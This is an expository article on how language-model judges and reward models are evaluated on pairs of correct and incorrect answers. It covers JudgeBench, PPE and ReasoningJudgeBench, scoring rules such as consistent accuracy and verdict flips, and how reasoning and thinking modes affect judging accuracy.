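# Reasoning Judges and Generative Reward Models on Hard Correctness Comparisons

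## What is a hard correctness comparison, and how is a judge scored on it?

A judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another language model, the generator. The judge is given a question and either chooses between two answers or scores a single answer. Human raters can do the same work, but slowly and at some cost, so developers now use judges to compare models and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

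A hard correctness comparison, or hard pair, consists of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same difficult question. It tests correctness alone, and a known solution or a test program determines which answer is correct. For some time researchers tested judges mainly by their agreement with human preferences. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *JudgeBench* that this method fails on difficult material, because crowd workers with limited time cannot reliably check a proof or a piece of code and may favour the answer that looks more plausible or is longer. They propose that an answer must first follow the instruction, and that correctness then takes priority over style.

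MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions, includes a question about which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model of 2024, correctly answered that it is the left lateral pterygoid, which pulls the left side of the jaw forward and so moves the jaw to the right. An equally fluent and confident wrong answer might name the right lateral pterygoid, on the reasoning that a movement to the right requires a muscle on the right. To pick the correct answer, a judge has to know some anatomy or work out the geometry.

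### The models that do the judging

The classical evaluator is the scalar reward model, which gives an answer a single number and writes nothing. Developers usually make one by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They train it on pairs with a marked better answer, using the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. If r(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, then

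P(a beats b | q) = σ(r(q, a) − r(q, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model so that the marked answer gets a high probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the size of each adjustment carries the factor 1 − σ(difference), so the adjustments shrink as the model becomes more confident in the marked answer. At test time, the model scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins. Each answer gets a single pass, so the model has to do any reasoning about its correctness within that pass.

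A generative reward model writes a critique and then gives a score or a verdict. On the jaw question, it might write that the second answer has the direction of pull backwards, and mark it down. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues point out in *J1* (2025) that a developer can use more computation on a difficult case with such a model, through a longer chain of thought or several samples, but can do neither with a scalar model. The distinction between generative reward models and judges is loose. Tan and colleagues regard judges as a form of generative reward model, since a judge's preferences can also serve as a training reward. In practice, a prompt alone turns an ordinary chat model into a judge, whereas a reward model needs training. Both can work pairwise, with the two answers side by side, or pointwise, with one answer at a time.

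A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a simple rule can check. A reasoning model need not have been trained as a judge. Given the jaw question and the two answers, it might first solve the problem itself, then check each answer for departures from that solution. The text it writes before the verdict is called its thinking.

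### How researchers build the pairs

JudgeBench is based on the idea that if a model gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, it will probably also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Tan and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that works on any set of questions whose answers can be checked automatically.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro (100 in each of 14 disciplines), LiveBench (logic puzzles and competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems). LiveBench's maintainers release new questions every month so that models cannot have seen them in training. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program graded every answer against the known solution. Questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong were dropped, because they yield no pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. This left 347 of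 the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, about a quarter.

The program that graded answers could mark a correct one wrong because of its format. GPT-4o was instructed to end each MMLU-Pro answer with its chosen letter repeated five times, and the program searched for the repeated letter. On the jaw question, GPT-4o correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", with a lowercase last letter, so the program found no match. If that answer had been used as the "incorrect" half of a pair, the label would have been false, and a judge could have spotted the slip without knowing any anatomy. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, therefore compared each answer with the solution regardless of format, and answers on which it disagreed with the program were discarded. The two agreed on 97.7% of 7,000 GPT-4o answers to MMLU-Pro questions, so the filter removed few of them.

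To balance the disciplines, the authors then took 11 pairs at random from each, which gives 154 knowledge pairs. Another 98 pairs test reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding, for a total of 350. (The paper's appendix puts mathematics at 46, but only 56 fits the total and the percentages in the results.)

GPT-4o writes both answers in each pair, so its habits of layout and phrasing cannot show a judge which one is correct. If the correct and wrong answers came from different models, a judge could go by those habits instead of the content. A weaker model's mistakes might also be easy to see, and judges tend to favour text from the same model as themselves. Length, another cue, is nearly equal, with correct answers in JudgeBench averaging 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and incorrect ones 561. However, using GPT-4o for both answers may make the set unusually difficult for GPT-4o itself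 as a judge. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, as the generator.

On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and on the 42 coding pairs it is nearly 8. Tan and colleagues checked the knowledge category by enlarging it from 154 pairs to 770. Six models kept their rank order, but individual scores moved by up to 4.3 points. Differences of two or three points between judges therefore deserve little weight.

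Xu, Zhou and colleagues thought the set was too small and too narrow, so in *J4R* (2025) they applied the same procedure to other kinds of question. Their ReasoningJudgeBench has 1,483 pairs: 598 that need several steps of inference, 260 in mathematics, 300 on specialist subjects, and 325 on what they call everyday reasoning, such as cause and effect. GPT-4o answered each question 20 times. When it gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, they kept the correct and incorrect answers that were closest in length. This controls for length more strictly than matching the averages, which can hide large differences within single pairs. GPT-4o did so poorly on recent problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, that it produced only 15 usable pairs, so they also used GPT-4.1-mini to generate answers for the mathematics split.

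The third collection is older, and easier in that its answers come from less capable models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part with human preferences and one with verifiable correctness. For the correctness part, they took up to 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. They sampled 32 answers per question from each of four fairly small or inexpensive models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They mostly dropped questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly to exclude cases in which a model reached the right option by luck after nonsensical reasoning. Such cases are a concern in all of these sets, because the labels are based only on the final answer, not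 the steps. Each remaining question contributed five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, for a total of nearly 12,800 pairs.

A result in PPE also suggests that length can hint at which answer is correct even when both come from the same model. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which scored only 31% on the coding pairs. If it picks the longer answer, as its name suggests, then picking the shorter one would have been right about 69% of the time, better than most of the reward models in the comparison. Perhaps models write more when they can't solve a programming problem. Evaluators need to check each set of pairs for such cues.

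### Two ways of counting

Many judges reverse their verdict when the two answers are swapped, which is called a verdict flip. The two common scoring rules treat flips very differently. Single-order accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right when it sees each pair once, normally in a random order. Frick and colleagues score PPE this way. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. JudgeBench uses this rule, and Tan and colleagues treat contradictory verdicts as a sign of guessing. Some judges may also declare a tie, and JudgeBench accepts one correct verdict plus one tie as correct, but not two ties.

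A judge's chance score depends on the scoring rule and, under consistent accuracy, also on how the judge guesses.

| Way of guessing | Single-order accuracy | Verdict flips | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fresh coin for each order | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Goes by some irrelevant feature of the text and ignores order | 50% | 0% | 50% |

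A judge that guesses by coin toss has to be right in both orders, which happens a quarter of the time. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in only one of the two orders, so it never gets credit for a pair. With a plain prompt, the small model Mistral-7B came close to this, choosing the first answer in 624 of 700 showings of the JudgeBench pairs, and Tan and colleagues report a score of 7.43% for it. In single-order scoring, an always-first judge gets 50% only if the correct answer comes first half of the time. In an earlier version of the *JudgeSense* (2026) benchmark, the correct answer always came first, and most judges got a perfect score that reflected only the order of the answers.

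The two rules are related by simple arithmetic. Suppose there are no ties and no unreadable verdicts. Every pair then falls into one of three classes: the judge is right in both orders, wrong in both, or it flips. A flipped pair contributes one correct verdict out of two. So

single-order accuracy, averaged over both orders = consistent accuracy + ½ × flip rate.

Suppose a judge averages 70% accuracy across the two orders and flips on 20% of pairs. Its consistent accuracy is 70 − 10 = 60%. Out of 100 pairs, it gets 60 right in both orders, 20 wrong in both, and 20 right in only one, which makes 120 + 20 = 140 correct verdicts out of 200, or 70%. One of the judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained comes close to this on JudgeBench, with 68.9% and 72.6% in the two orders, flips on 20.6% of pairs, and a consistent accuracy of 60.0%. Single-order accuracy alone doesn't determine consistent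 accuracy. A judge at 70% could have a consistent accuracy anywhere from 40%, if all its errors are flips, to 70%, if it never flips.

This makes it awkward to compare pairwise judges with scalar reward models. A scalar model cannot flip, because it scores each answer without seeing the other, so its two accuracies are equal except when there are exact ties. When it cannot distinguish the correct answer, it still scores one answer slightly higher and is right half of the time. A pairwise judge in the same position may well flip, and it then gets no credit for the pair under consistent accuracy.

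On JudgeBench, two 8-billion-parameter evaluators from Skywork, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1, score about nine points apart. The scalar reward model scores 62.29%, and the pairwise judge, which gives its verdict without an explanation, scores 53.43%. The pairwise judge never declares a tie, but it changes its verdict on 18.86% of the pairs when the two responses are swapped. It is right in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so its average single-order accuracy is 53.43 + 9.43 = 62.86%. That puts it ahead of the scalar model by two pairs out of 350, so on these figures the scoring rule accounts for the whole nine-point gap.

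Consistent accuracy is still useful to someone who runs a judge in both orders and discards the contradictions. They need both it and the flip rate to work out how often the remaining verdicts are correct. If every pair needs a verdict, one could instead run both orders and choose at random when they disagree. The expected accuracy of that procedure is consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, which is again the single-order average. That average therefore seems fairer for comparing a judge with a scalar model, which also has to give a verdict on every pair.

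Ties complicate scoring further. A pointwise judge that gives each answer a mark from 0 to 10 cannot flip, but it will often give both answers the same mark, and Whitehouse and colleagues report such ties in the same column as flips. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives half credit when a scalar model scores both answers exactly the same. A model that gave every answer the same score would get 50% under this rule and 0% under the JudgeBench rule. *mimeo* (2026) points out that when ties are possible, the rate at which a guesser agrees with itself across orders is no longer fixed, because it depends on how often the judge declares a tie.

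Researchers also apply different scoring rules to the same benchmark. Li and colleagues base their main accuracy figures for the 350 JudgeBench pairs on one random order, whereas *VERA* (2026), which came out a month later, still uses two-order accuracy. Xu and colleagues rescored PPE in both orders, so their PPE figures are far lower than those of Frick and colleagues. Whitehouse and colleagues report that an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scores 54.7% in one order and 30.2% on consistent accuracy on the PPE correctness pairs. A reader who saw these two figures in separate papers might think they came from very different judges, but each is about five points above what guessing at random each time would score.

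### Where judges stood in 2024

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with two prompts. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had to name the better answer without any explanation. Its consistent accuracy was 50.86% (178 of 350 pairs), and it did worst on knowledge (44.16%). With the other prompt, taken from the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4o had to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates with it and correct their mistakes. Its score rose to 56.57%, mostly through gains in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, while coding fell by one pair.

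The judge's own answer may not have caused the improvement. The Arena-Hard prompt also permits ties, and under the JudgeBench rule a tie in one order can make a pair count as correct when it would otherwise count as a flip. When Xu and colleagues later ran GPT-4o with a version of that prompt without the tie option, it scored 50.29%. Differences in wording or in the GPT-4o release may also have contributed.

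A judge that guesses separately in each order would score 25%, while one that guesses once per pair and sticks with that answer when the order is swapped would score 50%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.86% as no better than random, which is true only of the second kind of guessing. Since the plain prompt rules out ties, GPT-4o's average single-order accuracy must have been between 50.86% and 75.43%, depending on how often its verdict changed with the order. Its judgments were therefore somewhat informative, but not reliable. Having to judge its own answers does not by itself explain the low score, because with the Arena-Hard prompt GPT-4o did slightly worse on pairs generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.9%) than on its own.

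The five scalar reward models in the same study scored between 59.43% and 64.29%. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, had the lowest score but still beat GPT-4o under either prompt. Four of the five scored exactly 50% on coding. On PPE, where each evaluator sees the responses in only one order, the scalar models' advantage nearly disappears. The best of them averaged 69% over the five benchmarks, and Claude 3.5 with the Arena-Hard prompt averaged 68%. No evaluator of either kind scored above 63% on PPE's graduate-level science questions. The scalar models' lead on JudgeBench is therefore probably due in good part to the fact that their verdicts cannot change when the responses are swapped, and both kinds of evaluator had low accuracy on the most difficult questions. The early reasoning model o1-preview had already scored much higher on JudgeBench, at 75.43% with the Arena-Hard prompt.

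## How well do reasoning models judge when they are only prompted?

The simplest way to get a reasoning judge is to prompt an existing reasoning model to judge, with no further training. Tan and colleagues did this with four early reasoning models, keeping the Arena-Hard prompt fixed and changing only the model. GPT-4o, a chat model, was right in both orders on 56.57% of the 350 JudgeBench pairs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 73.14%, o1-preview 75.43%, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, 80.86% at its highest setting.

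That prompt has every judge write its own answer first, so GPT-4o also wrote a short analysis before its verdicts. The gap of 17 to 24 points is therefore between a judge that writes a short analysis when prompted and reasoning models that have learned to produce a long chain of thought.

With 350 pairs, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 350), or 2.1 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. The interval for GPT-4o's score extends about 5. R1 and o1-preview are eight pairs apart, a gap too small to rank them, but both are clearly ahead of GPT-4o. But o1-mini scored only 65.71%, five pairs more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best chat model at 64.29%.

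### More thinking from the same model

Users of o3-mini can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which changes how much it reasons before answering. With the same prompt and pairs, it scored 70.57% at low effort, 76.57% at medium and 80.86% at high. The model is the same each time, so differences in knowledge or training data can't explain this rise.

High effort gained a net 36 pairs over low effort, more than half of them in the reasoning category. Even if one treats the two runs as independent samples, the difference of 10.3 points is a little over three standard errors. The two steps that make up this difference, 6.0 and 4.3 points, are each less than two standard errors under the same assumption. The overall gain is therefore fairly secure, but it is unclear from these scores whether improvement is already slowing at high effort.

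### A second set of pairs

Xu and colleagues ran several of the same models on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench. They ran o3-mini at medium effort and used the full o1 instead of o1-preview. They used the Arena-Hard prompt without the tie option. The last column of the table gives the share of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders, correct or not.

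| Judge | JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues | JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues | ReasoningJudgeBench | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.57% | 50.29% | 45.25% | 73.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.14% | 74.86% | 58.53% | 72.89% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 76.57% | 76.28% | 65.14% | 83.41% |
| o1 | 75.43% (preview) | 83.71% | 73.10% | 87.53% |

All four judges score lower on ReasoningJudgeBench, but their ranking is the same. With 1,483 pairs, the 95% interval is only about 2.5 points either way, and o1 leads GPT-4o by nearly 28 points.

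R1 changes its verdict on 27% of these pairs when the two answers are swapped, about as often as GPT-4o. But when R1 picks the same answer in both orders, it is right 80% of the time (58.53 out of 72.89), compared with 62% for GPT-4o and 84% for o1. R1 is therefore nearly as reliable as o1 when its verdicts are consistent, though that happens on fewer pairs. If every verdict was readable, R1's accuracy averaged over the two orders is 58.53 + 13.56 = 72.1%, and o1's is 79.3%. R1 trails o1 by about 7 points on this average, and by nearly 15 when a changed verdict counts as a failure.

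R1 and o1 have similar consistent accuracy (71.89% and 72.90%) on the mathematics, science and coding parts of PPE, where the answers come from weaker generators. GPT-4o scores 50.86% on the same parts.

A strong chat model can also match an early reasoning model. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that was not trained to produce a long chain of thought, scored 59.68% on ReasoningJudgeBench, about one percentage point above R1.

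### How much depends on the prompt

R1 got nearly the same number of JudgeBench pairs right in both papers, 256 in the earlier one and 262 in the later one, but its scores by subject differ much more. In coding, it fell from 39 of 42 pairs (92.86%) to 30 (71.43%). It also got nine fewer pairs right in reasoning, but 19 more in knowledge and five more in mathematics.

The missing tie option could account for some of the drop in coding, since R1 could no longer get credit for a pair by declaring a tie in one order, but it doesn't explain why the knowledge score improved. R1 may also have run on different servers with different sampling settings, and its verdicts vary somewhat from run to run. The coding difference would be between two and three standard errors if the two results were independent samples, but it is the largest of four differences, so chance may have contributed. Neither paper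 isolates the effect of the wording.

o3-mini at medium effort scored almost the same in both papers. It got 268 pairs right in one and 267 in the other, including 39 of the 42 coding pairs each time. GPT-4o's score dropped by about six points from one paper to the other. Xu and colleagues also replaced the prompt for CompassJudger, a family of models trained as judges, with their own. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 3.14 points, while the 14-billion and 32-billion versions lost 4.00 and 4.57. Changing the prompt can therefore reverse the ranking of two judges that are a few points apart.

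Stronger judges may depend less on how the prompt organises their work. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) compared a plain request for a mark out of ten with a procedure in which the judge rates the relative importance of criteria, two at a time. A calculation then turns these ratings into weights for the final mark. They used the 620 pairs in JudgeBench's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 69.83% for the plain mark to 77.60% for a combination of the two methods. With Qwen3.5-35B, from Alibaba, the plain mark reached 87.38%, and none of the structured variants on the same scale beat it.

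Some of the improvement for weaker judges may come from breaking ties. In one example from He and colleagues, the judge gives both answers the same plain mark, but the weighted marks differ. Switching from a ten-point scale to a five-point one changed the plain scores by at most two points.

### Scores in 2026

By 2026 the best prompted judges scored above 90% on JudgeBench, but researchers had largely stopped reporting consistent accuracy, so these scores are hard to compare with earlier ones.

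*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) mainly studies why judges prefer different answers when neither is wrong, but it also reports the accuracy of 21 models before they were adapted to labelled data. On JudgeBench, Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 93.5%, Qwen3.6-27B 90.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 71.4%. These scores come from 154 pairs, a held-out quarter of the 617, so Kimi-K3 judged four more pairs correctly than Qwen3.6-27B.

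Each judge saw each pair in only one order, and an unreadable verdict counted as wrong. If Kimi-K3 were equally accurate in the other order, its consistent accuracy (the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders) could range from 87.0%, if swapping the order corrected all its errors, to 93.5%, if it corrected none. Cao and colleagues had also screened their whole collection of pairs with a Qwen model, which could have removed difficult pairs. The screening can have removed very few here, because the two JudgeBench sets contain only 620 pairs in total.

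In Cao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.4%, ten points below Qwen3.5-4B's 81.2%, even though it has 1.7 trillion parameters and Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion. The most likely reason is that Qwen3.5-4B thought before giving its verdict and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on all 350 of the original JudgeBench pairs. The model scored 65.6% when it gave only a verdict and 84.0% when it could think for up to 4,000 tokens. Cao and colleagues' figure is much closer to the second score, so their Qwen models probably thought first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score is closer to those of chat models in their study, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, which both scored 66.9%. Perhaps it ran with thinking switched off, or lost verdicts because of formatting. In either case, its score probably understates how well it can judge.

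Not every reasoning model judged well. In the same study, three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored between 50.6% and 60.4%.

Subramanian's own results for the strongest judges are easier to interpret, because he used all 350 pairs and averaged over both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking scored 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1%.

| Judge | Source | Pairs | What the score measures | Accuracy |
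|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | Subramanian | 350 | verdicts, average of both orders | 94.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | Cao and colleagues | 154 | verdicts, one order | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | Subramanian | 350 | verdicts, average of both orders | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Cao and colleagues | 154 | verdicts, one order | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | He and colleagues | 620 | marks out of ten | 87.4% |
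| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking | Subramanian | 350 | verdicts, one order | 84.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | He and colleagues | 620 | marks out of ten | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cao and colleagues | 154 | verdicts, one order | 71.4% |

Opus 5.5 averages 94.7% over both orders, so its consistent accuracy is at least 89.4%, even if every error is a flip. That is at least 8 points higher than o3-mini at high effort, so the more lenient scoring doesn't fully explain the progress since the first reasoning judges.

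Judges also score high on RewardBench 2, though their scores are closer together. The benchmark covers correctness and other qualities, such as safety, and usually asks the judge to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. On a sample of 300 items, Subramanian found scores of 88.5% for Opus 5.5 with thinking, 87.8% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 82.7% for GPT-5.6 without it. Cao and colleagues turned the benchmark's items into pairs, on which Kimi-K3 scored 94.4%. The two formats are hard to compare, because a judge that gets each of three independent comparisons right 94.4% of the time would pick the best of four answers only 84% of the time.

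*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports 87% on RewardBench 2 for Qwen3 32B, which has a thinking mode, and 83% for Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model. This four-point gap is small compared with the gaps on JudgeBench, perhaps because many RewardBench 2 items don't require the judge to work out a difficult answer.

### What do scores near the ceiling mean?

Opus 5.5 scores 94.7% on JudgeBench, getting about 19 of the 350 pairs wrong. GPT-5.6 with reasoning gets about 24 wrong. Some of those pairs may be mislabeled. With so few errors left, JudgeBench can no longer distinguish well between the best judges. The high scores might reflect better judging, but the models may also have seen the questions in training, and the pairs may have become easy because an older model wrote the answers.

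Judges have improved since 2024 even without written reasoning, so thinking before the verdict accounts for only part of the rise in accuracy. GPT-5.6 scores 84.4% averaged over both orders when it gives only a verdict, whereas GPT-4o could have averaged at most 75.43% with its verdict-only prompt. Subramanian also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing anything. The best of them on JudgeBench, d1-ultra, scored 84.6%, about 20 points more than the best scalar reward model of 2024.

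Contamination is a real possibility because MMLU-Pro's questions and answers are public, and Tan and colleagues put the finished pairs online with their labels in 2024. LiveBench limits contamination by releasing new questions monthly, but JudgeBench has kept the same ones since 2024 and so has lost that protection. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, may have had a similar problem. The strongest models reached 97% on its mathematics and code questions, and Tan and colleagues suspected that this was because developers often train reward models on PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematical solutions that overlaps with the test.

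The evidence about contamination on JudgeBench itself is indirect. Contamination can't easily explain why o3-mini gained ten points with more reasoning effort, since its training data stayed the same, although longer thinking might help a model recall something it has seen. It also can't easily explain o1's lead on ReasoningJudgeBench. Xu and colleagues published those pairs in 2025, after o1 came out, so o1 could have seen many of the questions but not the pairs. Seeing a question also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. On the multi-hop part, where nearly three quarters of the pairs come from question sets published between 2018 and 2022, o1 scored 78%.

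These arguments apply to the models of 2024 and early 2025. Opus 5.5 and Kimi-K3 came out long after the labelled JudgeBench pairs, so their scores could include some memorisation. A direct way to test this would be to build new pairs by the same procedure, using questions written after a judge's training data ends, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

The age of the generator probably matters more. The pairs come from questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable, and judging them is much easier for a model that can answer those questions reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.3% as a judge on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on the pairs it had generated itself. The Claude pairs are no longer difficult for recent judges, since He and colleagues included all 270 of them and Qwen3.5-35B still got 87% right overall.

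A score of 94.7% is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 can tell correct from incorrect answers written by a 2024 model. Testing whether it can check its own answers would require pairs that it wrote, on questions it sometimes gets wrong. Newer and harder test sets come closer to this.

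## Does the thinking help, or is the judge only a better problem solver?

Reasoning models differ from chat models in two ways, and either could explain their lead as judges. They write at length before the verdict, which lets them compare the two answers in detail. They are also better at solving difficult problems, and a judge that can solve the problem only has to check which answer matches its solution. If problem solving explains the whole lead, a developer who wants a better judge can pick the model with the best scores on problem-solving benchmarks.

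The two explanations are hard to separate because a reasoning model also solves the problem in its written thinking. Turning the thinking off removes both the comparison and the solution.

### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues had four chat models directly answer the questions behind the JudgeBench pairs, then compared the models' solving and judging scores. The table reports judging scores as consistent accuracy with the Arena-Hard prompt.

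| Model | All 350: solves / judges | Mathematics (56): solves / judges | Coding (42): solves / judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57% / 56.57% | 58.93% / 75.00% | 73.81% / 59.52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% / 64.29% | 60.71% / 66.07% | 88.10% / 64.29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71% / 56.86% | 67.86% / 69.64% | 66.67% / 50.00% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% / 47.14% | 37.50% / 64.29% | 64.29% / 26.19% |

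(The paper gives Llama's solving score as 63.27% in mathematics and 67.86% in reasoning. No whole number out of 56 comes to 63.27%, but 62 out of 98 does, and there are 98 reasoning pairs. The two figures seem to have changed places, and the table puts them back.)

Three of the four models have overall scores within two points of each other, and all four rank in the same order on both tasks. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge a pair is highly correlated with the ability to solve the problem, although four models is a small sample for a claim about correlation.

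All four models judge mathematics better than they solve it, though Llama does so by only one pair. In coding, the four together solved 123 of 168 problems but judged only 84 of 168 pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code. Another likely reason is that a mathematics problem usually has a single final answer, which the judge can compare with its own. Two correct programs can look very different, so a judge that has written a working program still has to find the bug in another. Reasoning models can evidently do this, since o3-mini at high effort judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

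Similar percentages also don't mean the two tasks are equally difficult. A solver that guesses on a ten-option question is right 10% of the time, while a judge that guesses gets a consistent accuracy of 25% or more unless it favours one position. GPT-4o's solving score was also bound to fall in the middle, because the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

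### A toy model of judging by solving

A simple model gives the expected judging score for a judge that only solves the question and looks for its own answer. The model is an illustration, not a result from any of these studies.

Suppose the judge solves the question with probability s. It then recognises the correct answer and picks it. When it fails, it makes the same mistake as the generator with probability m, finds its own wrong answer among the two, and picks that. Otherwise its answer matches neither, and it guesses. Single-order accuracy is then

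A = s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/2.

A judge that solves half of the questions (s = 0.5) scores 75% if it never shares the generator's mistakes (m = 0), and 60% if it shares them in 60% of its failures (m = 0.6). The formula can also be written as A = ½ + ½[s − m(1 − s)], so the judge falls below 50% when it repeats the generator's errors more often than it solves the question. For example, it scores 36% with s = 0.2 and m = 0.6.

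A judge from the same family as the generator, or trained on similar data, probably has a higher m. This would fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop of nearly 20 points on the pairs it had generated. But its s may also have been lower on those pairs, because the questions were chosen for being difficult for it.

For GPT-4o, with s = 0.546 and m = 0, the model predicts a single-order accuracy of 77.3%, but JudgeBench requires a correct verdict in both orders. If the judge reaches the same answer to the question in both orders and guesses independently each time it has to guess, its consistent accuracy would be s + (1 − s)/4, or 65.9%. If it solves each question afresh in each order, with independent chances of success, the figure would be 0.773², or 59.7%. GPT-4o scored 56.57%, below both. It probably shared some of the generator's mistakes, since it was the generator. In any case, its overall score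 gives no evidence that seeing the two answers helped it beyond what solving and guessing would achieve.

The toy model leaves out checking. A judge might find a faulty step in a proof it could not have written, and would then do better than the formula predicts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's mathematics scores are weak evidence of this, because they cover only 56 pairs. It solved 37.5% of the problems, which gives a consistent accuracy of at most 53% if it guesses independently for each order of the answers, yet it judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. However, a judge that guessed the same answer in both orders could reach 69% without checking anything.

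### Does solving a question predict judging it?

A model that is good on average at both answering questions and judging answers may still succeed at the two tasks on different questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at individual questions in *Do Before You Judge*. Eleven judges, all asked to reason step by step, marked single answers from three relatively weak models as correct or incorrect. The judges also answered the same questions themselves.

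The judges scored far higher on questions they could answer, but a judge with no ability could show a similar gap. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 90.84% on questions it had answered correctly and 35.31% on the rest, and the other ten judges showed gaps in the same direction. F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge finds, so it depends heavily on how many answers are correct to begin with. If 80% of the answers to easy questions are correct, a judge that marks everything correct has an F1 score of 89% on them. If only 20% of the answers to difficult questions are correct, the same judge scores 33% there.

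The judges marked too many answers as correct, by between 11 and 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was correct, the correlation between solving a question and judging it was weak. Giving the judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. This suggests that a judge with a short chain of thought does not reliably work out and use its own solution, even when it could. A stronger correlation does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a judge that follows its own answer more closely also follows its own mistakes.

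Hard pairs remove the bias towards "correct" because exactly one of the two answers is right, so the weak link may not fully apply to them.

A judge's prior beliefs can also outweigh its instructions. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges marked answers against a supplied reference, which the researchers had sometimes swapped for a different one. Judges, including larger models, often failed to follow the swapped reference when it conflicted with their prior beliefs. Perhaps a remembered fact influences the verdict without prompting, but the judge must write out a multi-step solution before it can have that effect.

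### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models can run with or without thinking, so researchers can test the effect of thinking without changing the model's weights. The most relevant results for hard pairs are Subramanian's on JudgeBench, where thinking added 18.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 8.7 for GPT-5.6.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a more detailed comparison on the first RewardBench with three small Qwen3 models, showing each pair in both orders. The benchmark's Reasoning category, which contains mathematics and code, is the closest to hard pairs. Its Chat Hard category contains subtler comparisons between chat answers. In a further test, the judge answered without thinking but received a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

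| Judge | Reasoning, no thinking | Reasoning, reference but no thinking | Reasoning, thinking | Chat Hard, no thinking | Chat Hard, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.53% | 50.11% | 70.32% | 44.52% | 46.60% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.79% | 74.41% | 86.92% | 46.60% | 60.14% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.06% | 85.65% | 96.08% | 60.09% | 78.78% |

Thinking added 19 to 21 points in the Reasoning category at every model size. In Chat Hard it added almost nothing for the smallest model, so a judge needs some ability before thinking can help it there. On ordinary chat, the 4B model gained only about one point, from 95.11% to 96.09%.

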